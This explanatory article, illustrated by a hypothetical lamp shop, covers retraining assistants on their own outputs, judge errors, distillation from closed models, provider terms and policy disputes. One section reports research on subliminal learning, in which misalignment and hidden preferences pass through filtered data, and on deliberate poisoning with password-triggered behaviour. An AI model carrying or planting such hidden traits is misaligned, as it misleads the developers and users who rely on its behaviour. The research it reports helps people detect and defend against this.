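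The answers don't have the same protection. Suppose customers often ask why a lamp won't switch on, and one answer in 1,000 suggests checking the fuse in the plug. If no answer in the training set mentions the fuse, the suggestion can become even rarer or disappear, and new questions from customers won't bring it back.

Ott's thesis contains the closest mathematical match to this situation. In each round, a stable group of users sends new questions, the current model answers with some random error, and the next model learns from those answers. For linear regression, the expected error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the developer trains only on the latest answers, but stays bounded if the developer trains on the answers from every round.

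In Ott's model, however, the first version is already perfect. Keeping the old answers limits new errors, but it can't correct an error that was there from the start, such as the lamp shop's 14-day rule. Correcting that error takes information from outside the model, such as an employee's correction or a judge's verdict.

The mathematical models also assume that the right answer never changes. When the lamp shop changes a policy, it has to rewrite or remove the answers that have become wrong, even if it keeps the rest. It also helps to start each round from the original open-weight model rather than the latest version, because errors can then reach the new model only through the training examples, where the shop can find them.

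None of these studies repeatedly fine-tuned a modern assistant on its own answers to new customer requests. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave fresh real data and human filtering to future work, and Kang and colleagues tested only one round. The theory also covers average error more than variety. Ott proves that a bell curve keeps some of its variance if the data accumulates, but we can infer little from that about how a chatbot's wording would change over ten rounds.

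### Narrowing style

Style can narrow much faster than it would from sampling error alone, because many apps make their assistants' output less random. A low temperature makes likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the model squares the probability of each option and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose employees open 60% of their replies with "Hello" and 40% with "Good morning", and a model learns these proportions exactly. At a temperature of 0.5, the model will open 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of its answers with "Hello". If the shop trains the next model on those answers and again runs it at 0.5, the share rises further. The table shows how often each new model would choose "Hello" before the temperature setting raises that share. In the last column, the shop keeps the employees' replies and adds an equal number of new answers in each round.

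| Rounds of retraining | Newest answers only | All replies so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 65% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% |
| 3 | 96% | 72% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 75% |

Keeping the old replies slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it, because every new batch is skewed in the same direction. More customers wouldn't help, because the temperature setting causes the narrowing, not a small sample. A real model chooses among thousands of words and won't follow these numbers exactly, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0 when they replaced the old data.

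Nobody will mind if a lamp shop's assistant greets every customer the same way. Loss of variety matters more when a customer needs a different explanation from the usual one or writes in an uncommon dialect, and it would be serious for an app that helps people write stories. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes a broader concern in recent theories that repeated training on model output could keep narrowing the range of ideas available to society. Training on a single shop's log has little influence on that range, but it can still make the shop's own assistant monotonous.

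### Safeguards for repeated training

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) recommends keeping a permanent core of human data, limiting the share of synthetic text and avoiding very narrow generation settings. For the lamp shop, the core could be the replies employees wrote before the assistant existed, plus later replies they wrote or thoroughly corrected. If the assistant has to run at a low temperature, the shop can generate some extra training answers at a higher one and check them by hand.

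It is harder to say how much human text is enough. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) shows in a simple statistical model that training only on synthetic data always ends in collapse, and that when real data is included, the developer must still choose the amount of synthetic data carefully. Xie and Hu suggest 30% to 50% synthetic data for models that follow instructions and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial tasks, but they offer no experiments to support these limits. The OPT-125m models got only slightly worse with just 10% original data. No single percentage is likely to suit every app, so a developer should treat these figures as starting points for tests.

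A developer that has kept its original model, human replies and provenance records can recover from collapse by retraining from the original model. Xie and Hu also describe collapse as nearly impossible to reverse, which is true when the developer has only the collapsed model left.

To know when to go back, the shop has to measure more than average quality. It can count the distinct n-grams (sequences of a few words) in equal-sized samples of answers from each version. A falling count means the answers are becoming more alike. The shop also needs a separate test for rare requests, because a random sample of 200 requests has an 82% chance of containing no dimmer question. An employee could collect 50 unusual questions with correct answers, keep them out of the training data, and use them to compare every new version with both the first version and the previous one. The comparison with the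 first version matters because losing one correct answer per version is easy to dismiss as chance, but after ten versions it adds up to 10 of the 50.

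## Can an app keep improving by learning from its own selected answers?

An app can improve by training on its own answers if a judge picks out the good ones, but only while the judge's choices add information that the model lacks. The model answers requests, the judge accepts or rejects each answer, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the accepted ones and repeats the process. Researchers have long trained models this way on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. In a support chat, the judge is more often an employee, another model or the customer's reaction, and each of these is sometimes wrong.

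### How a judge's mistakes add up

Suppose the lamp shop's judge accepts 60% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. The share of bad answers in the training set depends on how good the assistant already is. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

| Share of answers that are good | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Failures among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 40% |
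| 50% | 300 | 50 | 14% |
| 80% | 480 | 20 | 4% |

If q is the share of good answers, t the share of good answers that the judge accepts and f the share of bad answers that it accepts, then

share of failures among accepted answers = (1 − q)f / (qt + (1 − q)f).

A judge strict enough for a good assistant can be far too lenient for a new one. To keep bad answers to 5% of the training set, this judge would have to reject about 87% of them when 80% of the assistant's answers are good, but over 99% when only 20% are good.

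A training set with 40% failures is still better than the assistant's own output, which had 80%. If each new model gave good answers exactly as often as its training examples did, the share of good answers would rise from 20% to 60%, then 90%, then 98%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning, using a mathematical model in which every answer is either good or bad. In that model, accuracy rises if t − f is positive, drifts if it is zero and falls if it is negative. For the lamp shop, t − f is 0.5, so the assistant should improve.

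This is too optimistic if the judge keeps making the same mistake. A judge whose instructions still contain the 14-day rule will accept every wrong answer about returns and reject every right one. For those questions t − f is −1, even if it is 0.5 overall. Training will then make the assistant worse at returns while it gets better at everything else.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied reinforcement learning where the tests that determine the reward wrongly pass some bad code. These errors didn't grow in any of three model families, which fits the theory, but they shrank in only one. In one run that looked fine on average, close to half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable group of tasks. This is a reason for developers to measure the judge's errors separately for each type of request.

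### The model learns what the judge knows

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of repeating this selection for many rounds. Its theory covers linear regression. The judge uses a rough and possibly slightly wrong estimate of the right answer, and accepts only generated examples that are close enough to that estimate.

In the short run, selection removes some of the random error that a model has when it has learned from little data. In the long run, the model converges on whatever the judge believes. Yi and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, the expected squared distance between the two after k rounds is at most

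ρ²ᵏ × the squared distance at the start, with ρ between 0 and 1.

A stricter judge makes the model converge faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

Suppose that deliveries take four days on average, the lamp shop's judge estimates 4.5, and the assistant's estimate starts at 3. If each round closes 30% of the gap to the judge's estimate, the assistant's rises to 3.45, 3.77 and 3.99. It is almost exactly right after three rounds, but further training moves it to 4.25 after five rounds and eventually to 4.5. An assistant that started at 3.8 would end up further from the truth than it began. The assistant's estimate settles on the right answer only if the judge has no systematic error.

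In the first of two experiments, Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own best images. A second model, trained on up to 60,000 real images, acted as the judge and kept the top 10% for each digit. The best generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. With weaker judges, the gains stopped early or reversed, and without a judge, the images deteriorated badly.

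In the second experiment, a language model with 135 million parameters summarised news articles over 15 rounds. The researchers kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written summaries. The model improved and then levelled off, while the version without selection made no clear progress.

In both cases, the judge had access to much more human data than the model had first learned from. A developer who already has a human-written answer for every request could train on those answers instead. Selection is more useful when the judge relies on information that the model can't copy, such as whether an answer passes a test or whether a customer keeps a product.

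### 127 simulated deployments

The longest experiments on this kind of training in an app come from *Learning through Discernment*, by Sirisilp Kongsilp. In most of them, a very small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. It received 30 shopping requests a day and had up to 15 steps to search, click and buy for each one. Every night, Kongsilp trained a LoRA adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted, called lessons, and on recent lessons from earlier nights. Kongsilp then tested the model on a fixed set of 50 tasks, scored from 0 to 100 by how well its purchases matched the requests.

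Kongsilp repeated this with different judges, usually with five runs for each. The simulated customers in the first experiments reacted plainly to the result, while those in later experiments behaved more like people and were sometimes polite about failures.

| Judge | Simulated customers | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Plain | 14.2 |
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
| The model itself | Plain | 27.0 |
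| The model itself, also shown the customer's words | Plain | 23.1 |
| The customer's stated verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 |
| First reader of reactions | Plain | 39.7 |
| Second reader of reactions | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Third reader of reactions | Realistic | 45.1 |

When answers were judged against the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Kongsilp continued one such run for a year, and the score was still 61 at the end.

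The model learned much less about shopping than these scores suggest. Before training, it bought something on only 19% of the test tasks and ran out of steps on most of the others. After 14 days of training in which the true outcome was used to judge its attempts, it bought something on 99%. The average score per purchase hardly changed, going from 67 to 63, so almost all of the gain came from learning to complete a purchase.

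When the model judged its own answers, it learned almost as fast at first. It averaged 55 on day 7, or 45 if it also saw the customer's words, and then lost about half of that in a week. In five year-long runs where it saw the customer's words, the score peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. Three of the five runs ended at 0. Kongsilp also tried four designs of the LoRA adapter, including some meant to protect earlier learning, and the score declined with all of them.

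### Thanks for trying

Separate small models interpreted the customer's reactions using the request, next move and words, but never the purchase. Kongsilp kept these models unchanged during a run so that the shopping model couldn't influence how it was judged.

The first reader worked fairly well with plain customers. Four of its five runs ended between 34 and 59, although each had trained on at most seven lessons in two weeks. The second reader was used with polite customers. One of them wanted size 6.5 loafers for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The customer replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this reply the top score with 92% confidence, so the failed attempt became a lesson. Three of the second reader's five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

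The third reader ignored any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict on the result. Kongsilp compared it with the second reader on 2,622 recorded reactions. The third reader mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8% with the second, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the runs that used the true outcome. The fifth learned from a single polite give-up on the first night and fell to 0.

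A larger reader may not solve this problem. Kongsilp used a 32-billion-parameter model to label the training data for the last two readers. The model also wrote some of the difficult reactions, and when it labelled them, it mislabelled half of the politely unhappy ones and half of the sarcastic ones as approval.

### Customers who cannot see the result

In WebShop, the simulated customers always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp therefore also tested the third reader on τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model didn't complete the task, but the customer called the result perfect, and the reader accepted it with 99% confidence.

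The reader understood the customers correctly, but the customers were mistaken, so 80% of the lessons were failures. In three 30-day runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of test tasks completed fell from 23% to 4%.

The lamp shop's customers are in the same position when the assistant says it has issued a refund, so the shop should take this label from its payment records.

### Scarce and lopsided lessons

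Keeping failures out of the lessons wasn't enough for lasting improvement. Kongsilp continued the runs with the third reader to day 60. The four that had done well fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, which was no better than self-judging. A two-week trial would not have shown this decline. Only 2% to 10% of these runs' lessons were failures, but clear approval was rare, so they had just two lessons a day, compared with about 20 with the true outcome.

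A shortage of lessons could explain the fade, but runs with the first reader kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer lessons. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to test whether scarcity alone causes the fade. Nobody has run that test yet.

Correct training examples can also come mostly from one kind of task. In τ²-bench, the model was trained on airline and retail requests, and the test also included telecom requests. Even when answers were selected by their true outcome, about three quarters of the training examples came from airline requests, because those were the ones the model could already solve. The table shows the share of test tasks that the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed before and after 30 days.

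| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom, never practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| Third reader of reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

The tests were small, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about ten points as noise. The drop in telecom performance is larger than that, and it occurred in all six runs with the true outcome, including three with the smaller model. If the lamp shop's assistant succeeds mostly on delivery questions, its accepted answers will be mostly about delivery too. The shop should rebalance the training set and also add corrected answers on the topics where the assistant usually fails.

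### Did the failures cause the decline?

Across 97 of the two-week WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The relationship is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures, and some of those become lessons. In runs where the model judged itself, the share of failures only weakly separated good runs from bad ones.

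The first night gives better evidence, because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reader of reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never received a lesson. A run had at most six lessons on its first night, so one failure could make up most of the training.

These experiments used very small models and simulated customers, with three to five runs for most judges. When a judge other than the true outcome rejected an attempt, the WebShop model got a second try, and training used the resulting preference pairs. This may explain part of the difference. The third reader had an advantage because its labelling instructions contained an example almost identical to the polite reply that had misled the second reader.

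Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, using mathematics problems and models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The model answered each problem several times, and reinforcement learning rewarded the most common answer. Accuracy rose and then collapsed. When the researchers used the true answers to find and remove the problems where the most common answer was wrong, training remained stable.

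They then looked for a remedy that needed true answers for only some of the problems. With only its own majority votes, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 36.5% on six mathematics tests, compared with 44.6% when it had the true answer to every problem. Adding true answers for a random 20% of the problems didn't help, and the model scored 35.5%. The method that worked used a small classifier to predict which majority votes were reliable. It then requested true answers for the doubtful problems where a correction would change the training most, up to 20% of all problems, and discarded the other doubtful ones. This raised the score to 43.6%. An employee with limited time should therefore check the doubtful answers first, and the shop should leave out any that nobody has checked.

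### Models that check their own work

Self-judging also fails in larger models. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways to reward a model for its own confidence or agreement with itself. All five first raised accuracy, then lowered it. With majority voting, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Runs with 512 or more problems collapsed, while those with 128 or fewer did not.

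He et al. explain that this training mostly makes a model surer of the answers it already prefers. When they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, its main answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases.

Research by He and colleagues found an exception when checking is much easier than solving. In a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the model wrote solutions and judged them itself, and its accuracy kept rising. A support assistant may have a similar advantage if it checks each reply against the shop's written policy, but the researchers tested only the puzzle.

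In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four code models for five rounds on programs the models had written, with 5,000 programs per round. They compared training with no review, with simple outside checks and with self-review. The outside checks tested whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. In self-review, the model ranked its own programs and was trained on the top quarter. The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a programming test, with the better version of each kind of review.

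| Model | Start | No review | Outside checks | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended far below its starting point. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification, and prove that a judge that accepts every answer with the same probability has the same effect as no judge. For such a judge, t would equal f in the lamp shop's formula, and the training set would contain the same share of failures as the assistant's output.

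Song and colleagues' results don't show that outside checks are better than self-review, however. Self-review had the highest final score for three of the four models, though for two of those three it did worse than the compile check on a second programming test. The researchers ran most comparisons only once, so small differences between the reviews may be due to chance. The outside checks were also weak. None of them tested whether a program solved its task, and a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a judge with that information would have worked. Adding 5% of fresh, verified programs didn't stop the decline either.

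### Checking the judge before training

An employee's blind check of random answers also gives the lamp shop estimates of t and f. The shop should repeat this check after each major update, because the new model will make different mistakes. It should also check the accepted answers directly. If an employee checks 50 of them at random and finds no failures, the true failure rate among accepted answers could still be as high as about 6%. The first training set is small enough to check completely, and in Kongsilp's runs a failure in that set did the most damage.

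## What are the risks of training on another company's model outputs?

Suppose the lamp shop's assistant runs on a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the shop wants to train its own open-weight model on the logged answers. An employee who checks the answers can find an outdated returns rule, but she can't tell from the text whether the provider's contract allows the training, or whether the answers will pass on some trait of the provider's model to the shop's.

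### Style without knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether a cheap model could catch up with ChatGPT by copying its answers. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and other skills, the imitators closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that were common in their training data.

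The student models had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not the knowledge behind it. Raters noticed the style at once but often didn't check the facts. More imitation data helped little, while starting from a larger model helped a lot. These findings are a reason to distrust the early claim, based on GPT-4's ratings, that Vicuna had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

Later experiments were more successful because the teacher also supplied its reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on just 1,000 problems, with reasoning and answers written by one of Google's Gemini models. It then solved 50% of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 27%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a Qwen model of the same size solved 72.6% of these problems after training on 800,000 examples from the larger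 R1, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones. A worked solution shows the student model each step, and the model had probably already learned most of the necessary mathematics. But such examples can't teach a model thousands of facts that they don't contain.

A shop's log usually has only short final answers, without worked reasoning. These are good for teaching a small model the shop's tone and most common tasks, but poor for teaching it to handle an unusual electrical fault as well as the teacher model would.

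### Owls in number sequences

A student model can also learn something that isn't visible in its training examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls. They then gave this teacher model short number sequences to continue. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

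When asked for its favourite animal in various ways, this student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Number sequences from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect. The results were similar for other animals and for trees.

Misalignment also passed through the numbers. Cloud and colleagues generated numbers with a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, then removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of a set of unrelated questions. The original model never did, and students of normal teachers did so less than 1% of the time. The effect also appeared when students trained on the teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems, even though the researchers kept only the correct, harmless-looking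 ones.

### Why the starting point matters

In most of the experiments with number sequences, the teacher model's trait passed to the student only if both came from the same base model. GPT-4.1 nano did not pick up traits from GPT-4.1 mini or Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which share the same initial weights according to Cloud and colleagues, did pass traits to each other. Putting the number sequences in a model's prompt instead of training on them didn't transfer the trait. The sequences therefore don't seem to contain a hidden message that any reader could learn to decode.

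A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0. The model's score for mentioning owls is b, and its score for writing a certain number is a + b. Someone raises the teacher's owl score by setting b to 1, which also raises its number score to 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only to match the teacher's number score. That score depends equally on both weights, so training raises them equally and stops when each is 0.5. The student's owl score is now half the teacher's, although owls never appeared in its training.

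A student whose number score is a + c and whose owl score is b can match the teacher's numbers perfectly without changing b.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version. Let Δ be the small change that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training examples respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

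ηJᵀJΔ.

To see whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The theorem shows that a single small training step from identical weights doesn't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about. Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps and uses sampled words instead of the teacher's full outputs, so the theorem makes the experimental results plausible but doesn't predict how strongly a given trait will transfer.

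### Later tests of the effect

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (late 2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens that pass a teacher model's preferences to its student. They found a small number of places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removed the effect. Small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts also mostly removed it, which suggests that accidental transfer is fragile.

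Two studies from 2026 are less reassuring. *Phantom Transfer* adapted the method to ordinary text and used it as a deliberate attack. The hidden trait survived even when another model paraphrased every example, and it spread between different models. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* showed that someone can plant a preference just by choosing which examples to keep from a normal set of preference pairs. That effect also appeared in models with different designs.

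The effect therefore requires a shared base model when the training data is number sequences, but using a different base model doesn't guarantee safety. Ordinary text carries far more meaning than numbers, and any model may be able to learn a slight slant that runs through thousands of sentences.

### What a filter can catch

| Problem in the teacher's answers | Can the shop filter it out? |
|---|---|
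| The old 14-day returns rule | Yes, by comparing answers with the written policy |
| The assistant calls itself ChatGPT | Yes, with a text search |
| Flattery or needless refusals | Partly, with a good judge |
| A hidden preference spread over harmless answers | Not reliably |

Subliminal learning complicates the usual advice to start each round of training from the original open-weight model. It requires the teacher and student to share a base model, and they do if last year's assistant was fine-tuned from that same open-weight model. Training on the assistant's logged answers could then pass on a bad habit even if an employee had removed every example of it.

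Logs from a closed model carry less of this risk, because the lamp shop's open-weight student almost certainly has different initial weights. A training set downloaded from a stranger carries more, since somebody may have poisoned it. Either way, the shop should compare the trained student with the original on questions that have nothing to do with lamps. This test can reveal a general change in behaviour, but not one that appears only after a secret password. *Phantom Transfer* planted that kind of change too.

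### What the contracts and licences say

OpenAI's services agreement for businesses gives the customer ownership of the output. It also forbids the customer to use that output to develop AI models that "compete with OpenAI's products and services", with two exceptions:

- The customer may train models that mainly categorise, classify or organise data, as long as it doesn't distribute them or offer them commercially to others.
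- The customer may fine-tune models that OpenAI itself provides for this purpose.

The second exception will soon be of little use, because OpenAI will end new self-serve training jobs in January 2027. Both exceptions come from the agreement's May 2025 version. A version for government customers, approved in April 2026, words OpenAI's ban the same way. The standard agreement has changed since May 2025, and the current version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms. A developer should therefore check both exceptions in the current text before relying on them.

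Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are broader. Without Anthropic's express approval, customers can't use the service to build any competing product or service, including by training competing models. They also can't help anyone else do this, so a shop can't give its log to a start-up that wants to train a rival to Claude.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using its services to develop models that compete with them. Even if the new model doesn't compete, developers may not train it on answers that Gemini based on a Google search, or on data from Google Maps. If the lamp shop's assistant can look up bulb prices with Google Search, the shop has to mark those answers in its log and leave them out of the training set.

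If an employee polishes replies with the free consumer version of a chatbot, another set of terms may apply. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Google's general consumer terms prohibit using its AI-generated content to develop any other machine-learning model, while its API terms prohibit this only for competing models.

Open-weight licences are usually more generous:

| Model and licence | Using its outputs to train another model |
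|---|---|
| Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss (Apache 2.0) | No restriction on outputs in the licence |
| DeepSeek-R1 (MIT) | DeepSeek expressly allows distillation |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 (Meta's own licence) | Allowed, but if the developer distributes the new model, its name must begin with "Llama" |
| Gemma 3 (Google's own terms) | Allowed, but a model trained to perform like Gemma inherits Gemma's terms |

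Licences change between versions of a model. Llama 2's prohibited using its outputs to improve other language models. A developer also needs permission both to fine-tune one model and to train it on another's outputs. The Apache licence lets the shop fine-tune Qwen3, but it doesn't cover training on answers from Claude.

### Three cases

Consider three models that the lamp shop might train on a closed model's answers.

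| Model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier that sorts the shop's own messages | Allowed under the first exception | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| A support assistant for the shop's own customers | Unclear | Unclear in the contract, apparently forbidden by the guidance | Unclear |
| A general assistant for sale | Forbidden | Forbidden without approval | Forbidden |

The classifier labels each message "delivery", "returns" or "safety". OpenAI's exception covers it as long as the shop doesn't share it with others. If the shop sold it to other lamp shops, the exception would no longer apply, and the sale would breach OpenAI's terms if the classifier competed with an OpenAI product. Anthropic's help page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, lists content categorisation among the permitted uses. Google names no exceptions, but the classifier hardly competes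 with Gemini.

The support assistant is the hardest case, and the one most small developers care about. It writes text, so OpenAI's classifier exception doesn't apply. Whether the training is allowed then depends on the word "compete", which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's contract defines. The shop can argue that it sells lamps, not language models, while the provider can argue that the new model replaces a service the shop used to pay for. The shop's reading seems more natural for an assistant that only answers the shop's own customers, but the question isn't settled. Courts often interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, but under Anthropic's terms neither side counts as the author.

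Anthropic's guidance says customers may train models that don't compete with Anthropic's own, such as summarisation tools. But it also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is what supervised fine-tuning does. Read literally, that would forbid even training the classifier on labels written by Claude. A shop that wants to train a support model on Claude's answers should therefore ask for written permission.

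A general assistant for sale would compete directly with all three providers, so the developer needs either a teacher model whose licence allows training competing models or answers written by people.

The same ban can apply to a shop that uses a closed model only as a judge, because the judge's verdicts are also outputs. A shop that uses thousands of verdicts to choose its training examples is using output to develop a model, which the ban forbids if the model competes with the judge's provider. The shop can use its customers' questions more freely, since OpenAI and Anthropic both let their own customers keep any rights they have in their inputs. It could have an open-weight model with a permissive licence answer the logged questions again, and let its employee correct the results.

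### Who owns an answer?

A customer who owns a model's output is still bound by any contractual limits they accepted on its use. OpenAI and Anthropic also transfer only the rights they have in the output, "if any", and Anthropic makes the transfer subject to the customer's compliance with its terms.

There may be no copyright to transfer. In the United States, copyright protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that a prompt alone usually doesn't give the user enough control over the result to count as its author. Copyright therefore probably doesn't protect an answer that the assistant wrote alone, but it may protect the passage the employee rewrote if that passage is original enough. Other countries may decide differently. Britain's 1988 copyright act, for instance, was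 written to protect some computer-generated works.

A provider's legal position is weaker against people who never agreed to its contract. Someone who finds a thousand ChatGPT answers on a public website has made no promise to OpenAI, and OpenAI may have no copyright to enforce. Providers therefore depend on contracts, blocking accounts and, increasingly, asking for new laws.

An answer can still infringe someone else's copyright, for example by repeating a passage from a book. Providers promise to cover some customers' legal costs in such disputes, but OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw that promise if the customer modified the output or combined it with other companies' products. A shop that trains Qwen3 on the output has arguably done both, so it shouldn't expect OpenAI to defend it if Qwen3 later repeats the passage. The same terms warn that generated code may fall under open-source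 licences, which matters to anyone who trains on a coding assistant's logs.

### Sixteen million exchanges

The biggest public dispute over distillation began on February 23, 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies got around this through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests that collected training data with unrelated customers' requests.

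| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, avoiding politically censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, controlling a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which would supply the worked steps that make distillation effective. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

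Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each. The lamp shop sends 15 times that many requests in a month, so no single account needed to look unusual. DeepSeek's whole total equals 15 months of the shop's traffic. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because coordinated accounts sent huge numbers of similar prompts, all aimed at skills that are valuable for training a model.

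It attributed each campaign to a company with "high confidence", using internet addresses, data attached to the requests, clues in the technical infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It described this evidence but didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The totals also don't measure how much the three companies' models improved as a result.

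In July, a White House official made a similar accusation about a newer model, claiming that Moonshot had covertly used Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Other models usually mistake Kimi K3's writing for Claude's, which fits the accusation, but Kimi could also have picked up the style from the many Claude answers on the public internet.

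### The model theft bill

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, is Congress's main attempt to punish this kind of extraction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection, according to a July report from Taiwan by 何 (2026) (*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it and sanction the Chinese labs involved.

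何 reports that a White House memo calls foreign extraction of model capabilities a threat to national security and says computer fraud and trade secret laws are insufficient to address it. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models depends on capabilities extracted from American ones, and recommended penalizing illicit extraction. A separate bipartisan bill would have the standards agency NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

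Critics of H.R. 8283 object that its definition of extraction relies too heavily on violations of a provider's terms. A private company writes those terms and can change them at any time, so federal sanctions would depend on wording that no legislature had approved. They would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against every company the government names as an attacker, and protection for open-source development and safety research.

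The narrower definition would better fit the conduct Anthropic describes. It would also keep honest developers out of a national security dispute over a word like "compete". Public debate often blurs this difference. Hansen, for example, defines distillation as something a company does "using false accounts", but Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate method, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

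### Are the labs being inconsistent?

AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, usually without asking, and now forbid others to train on what those models write. Critics see this as a double standard. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception to US copyright, but that building a library from pirated copies was not.

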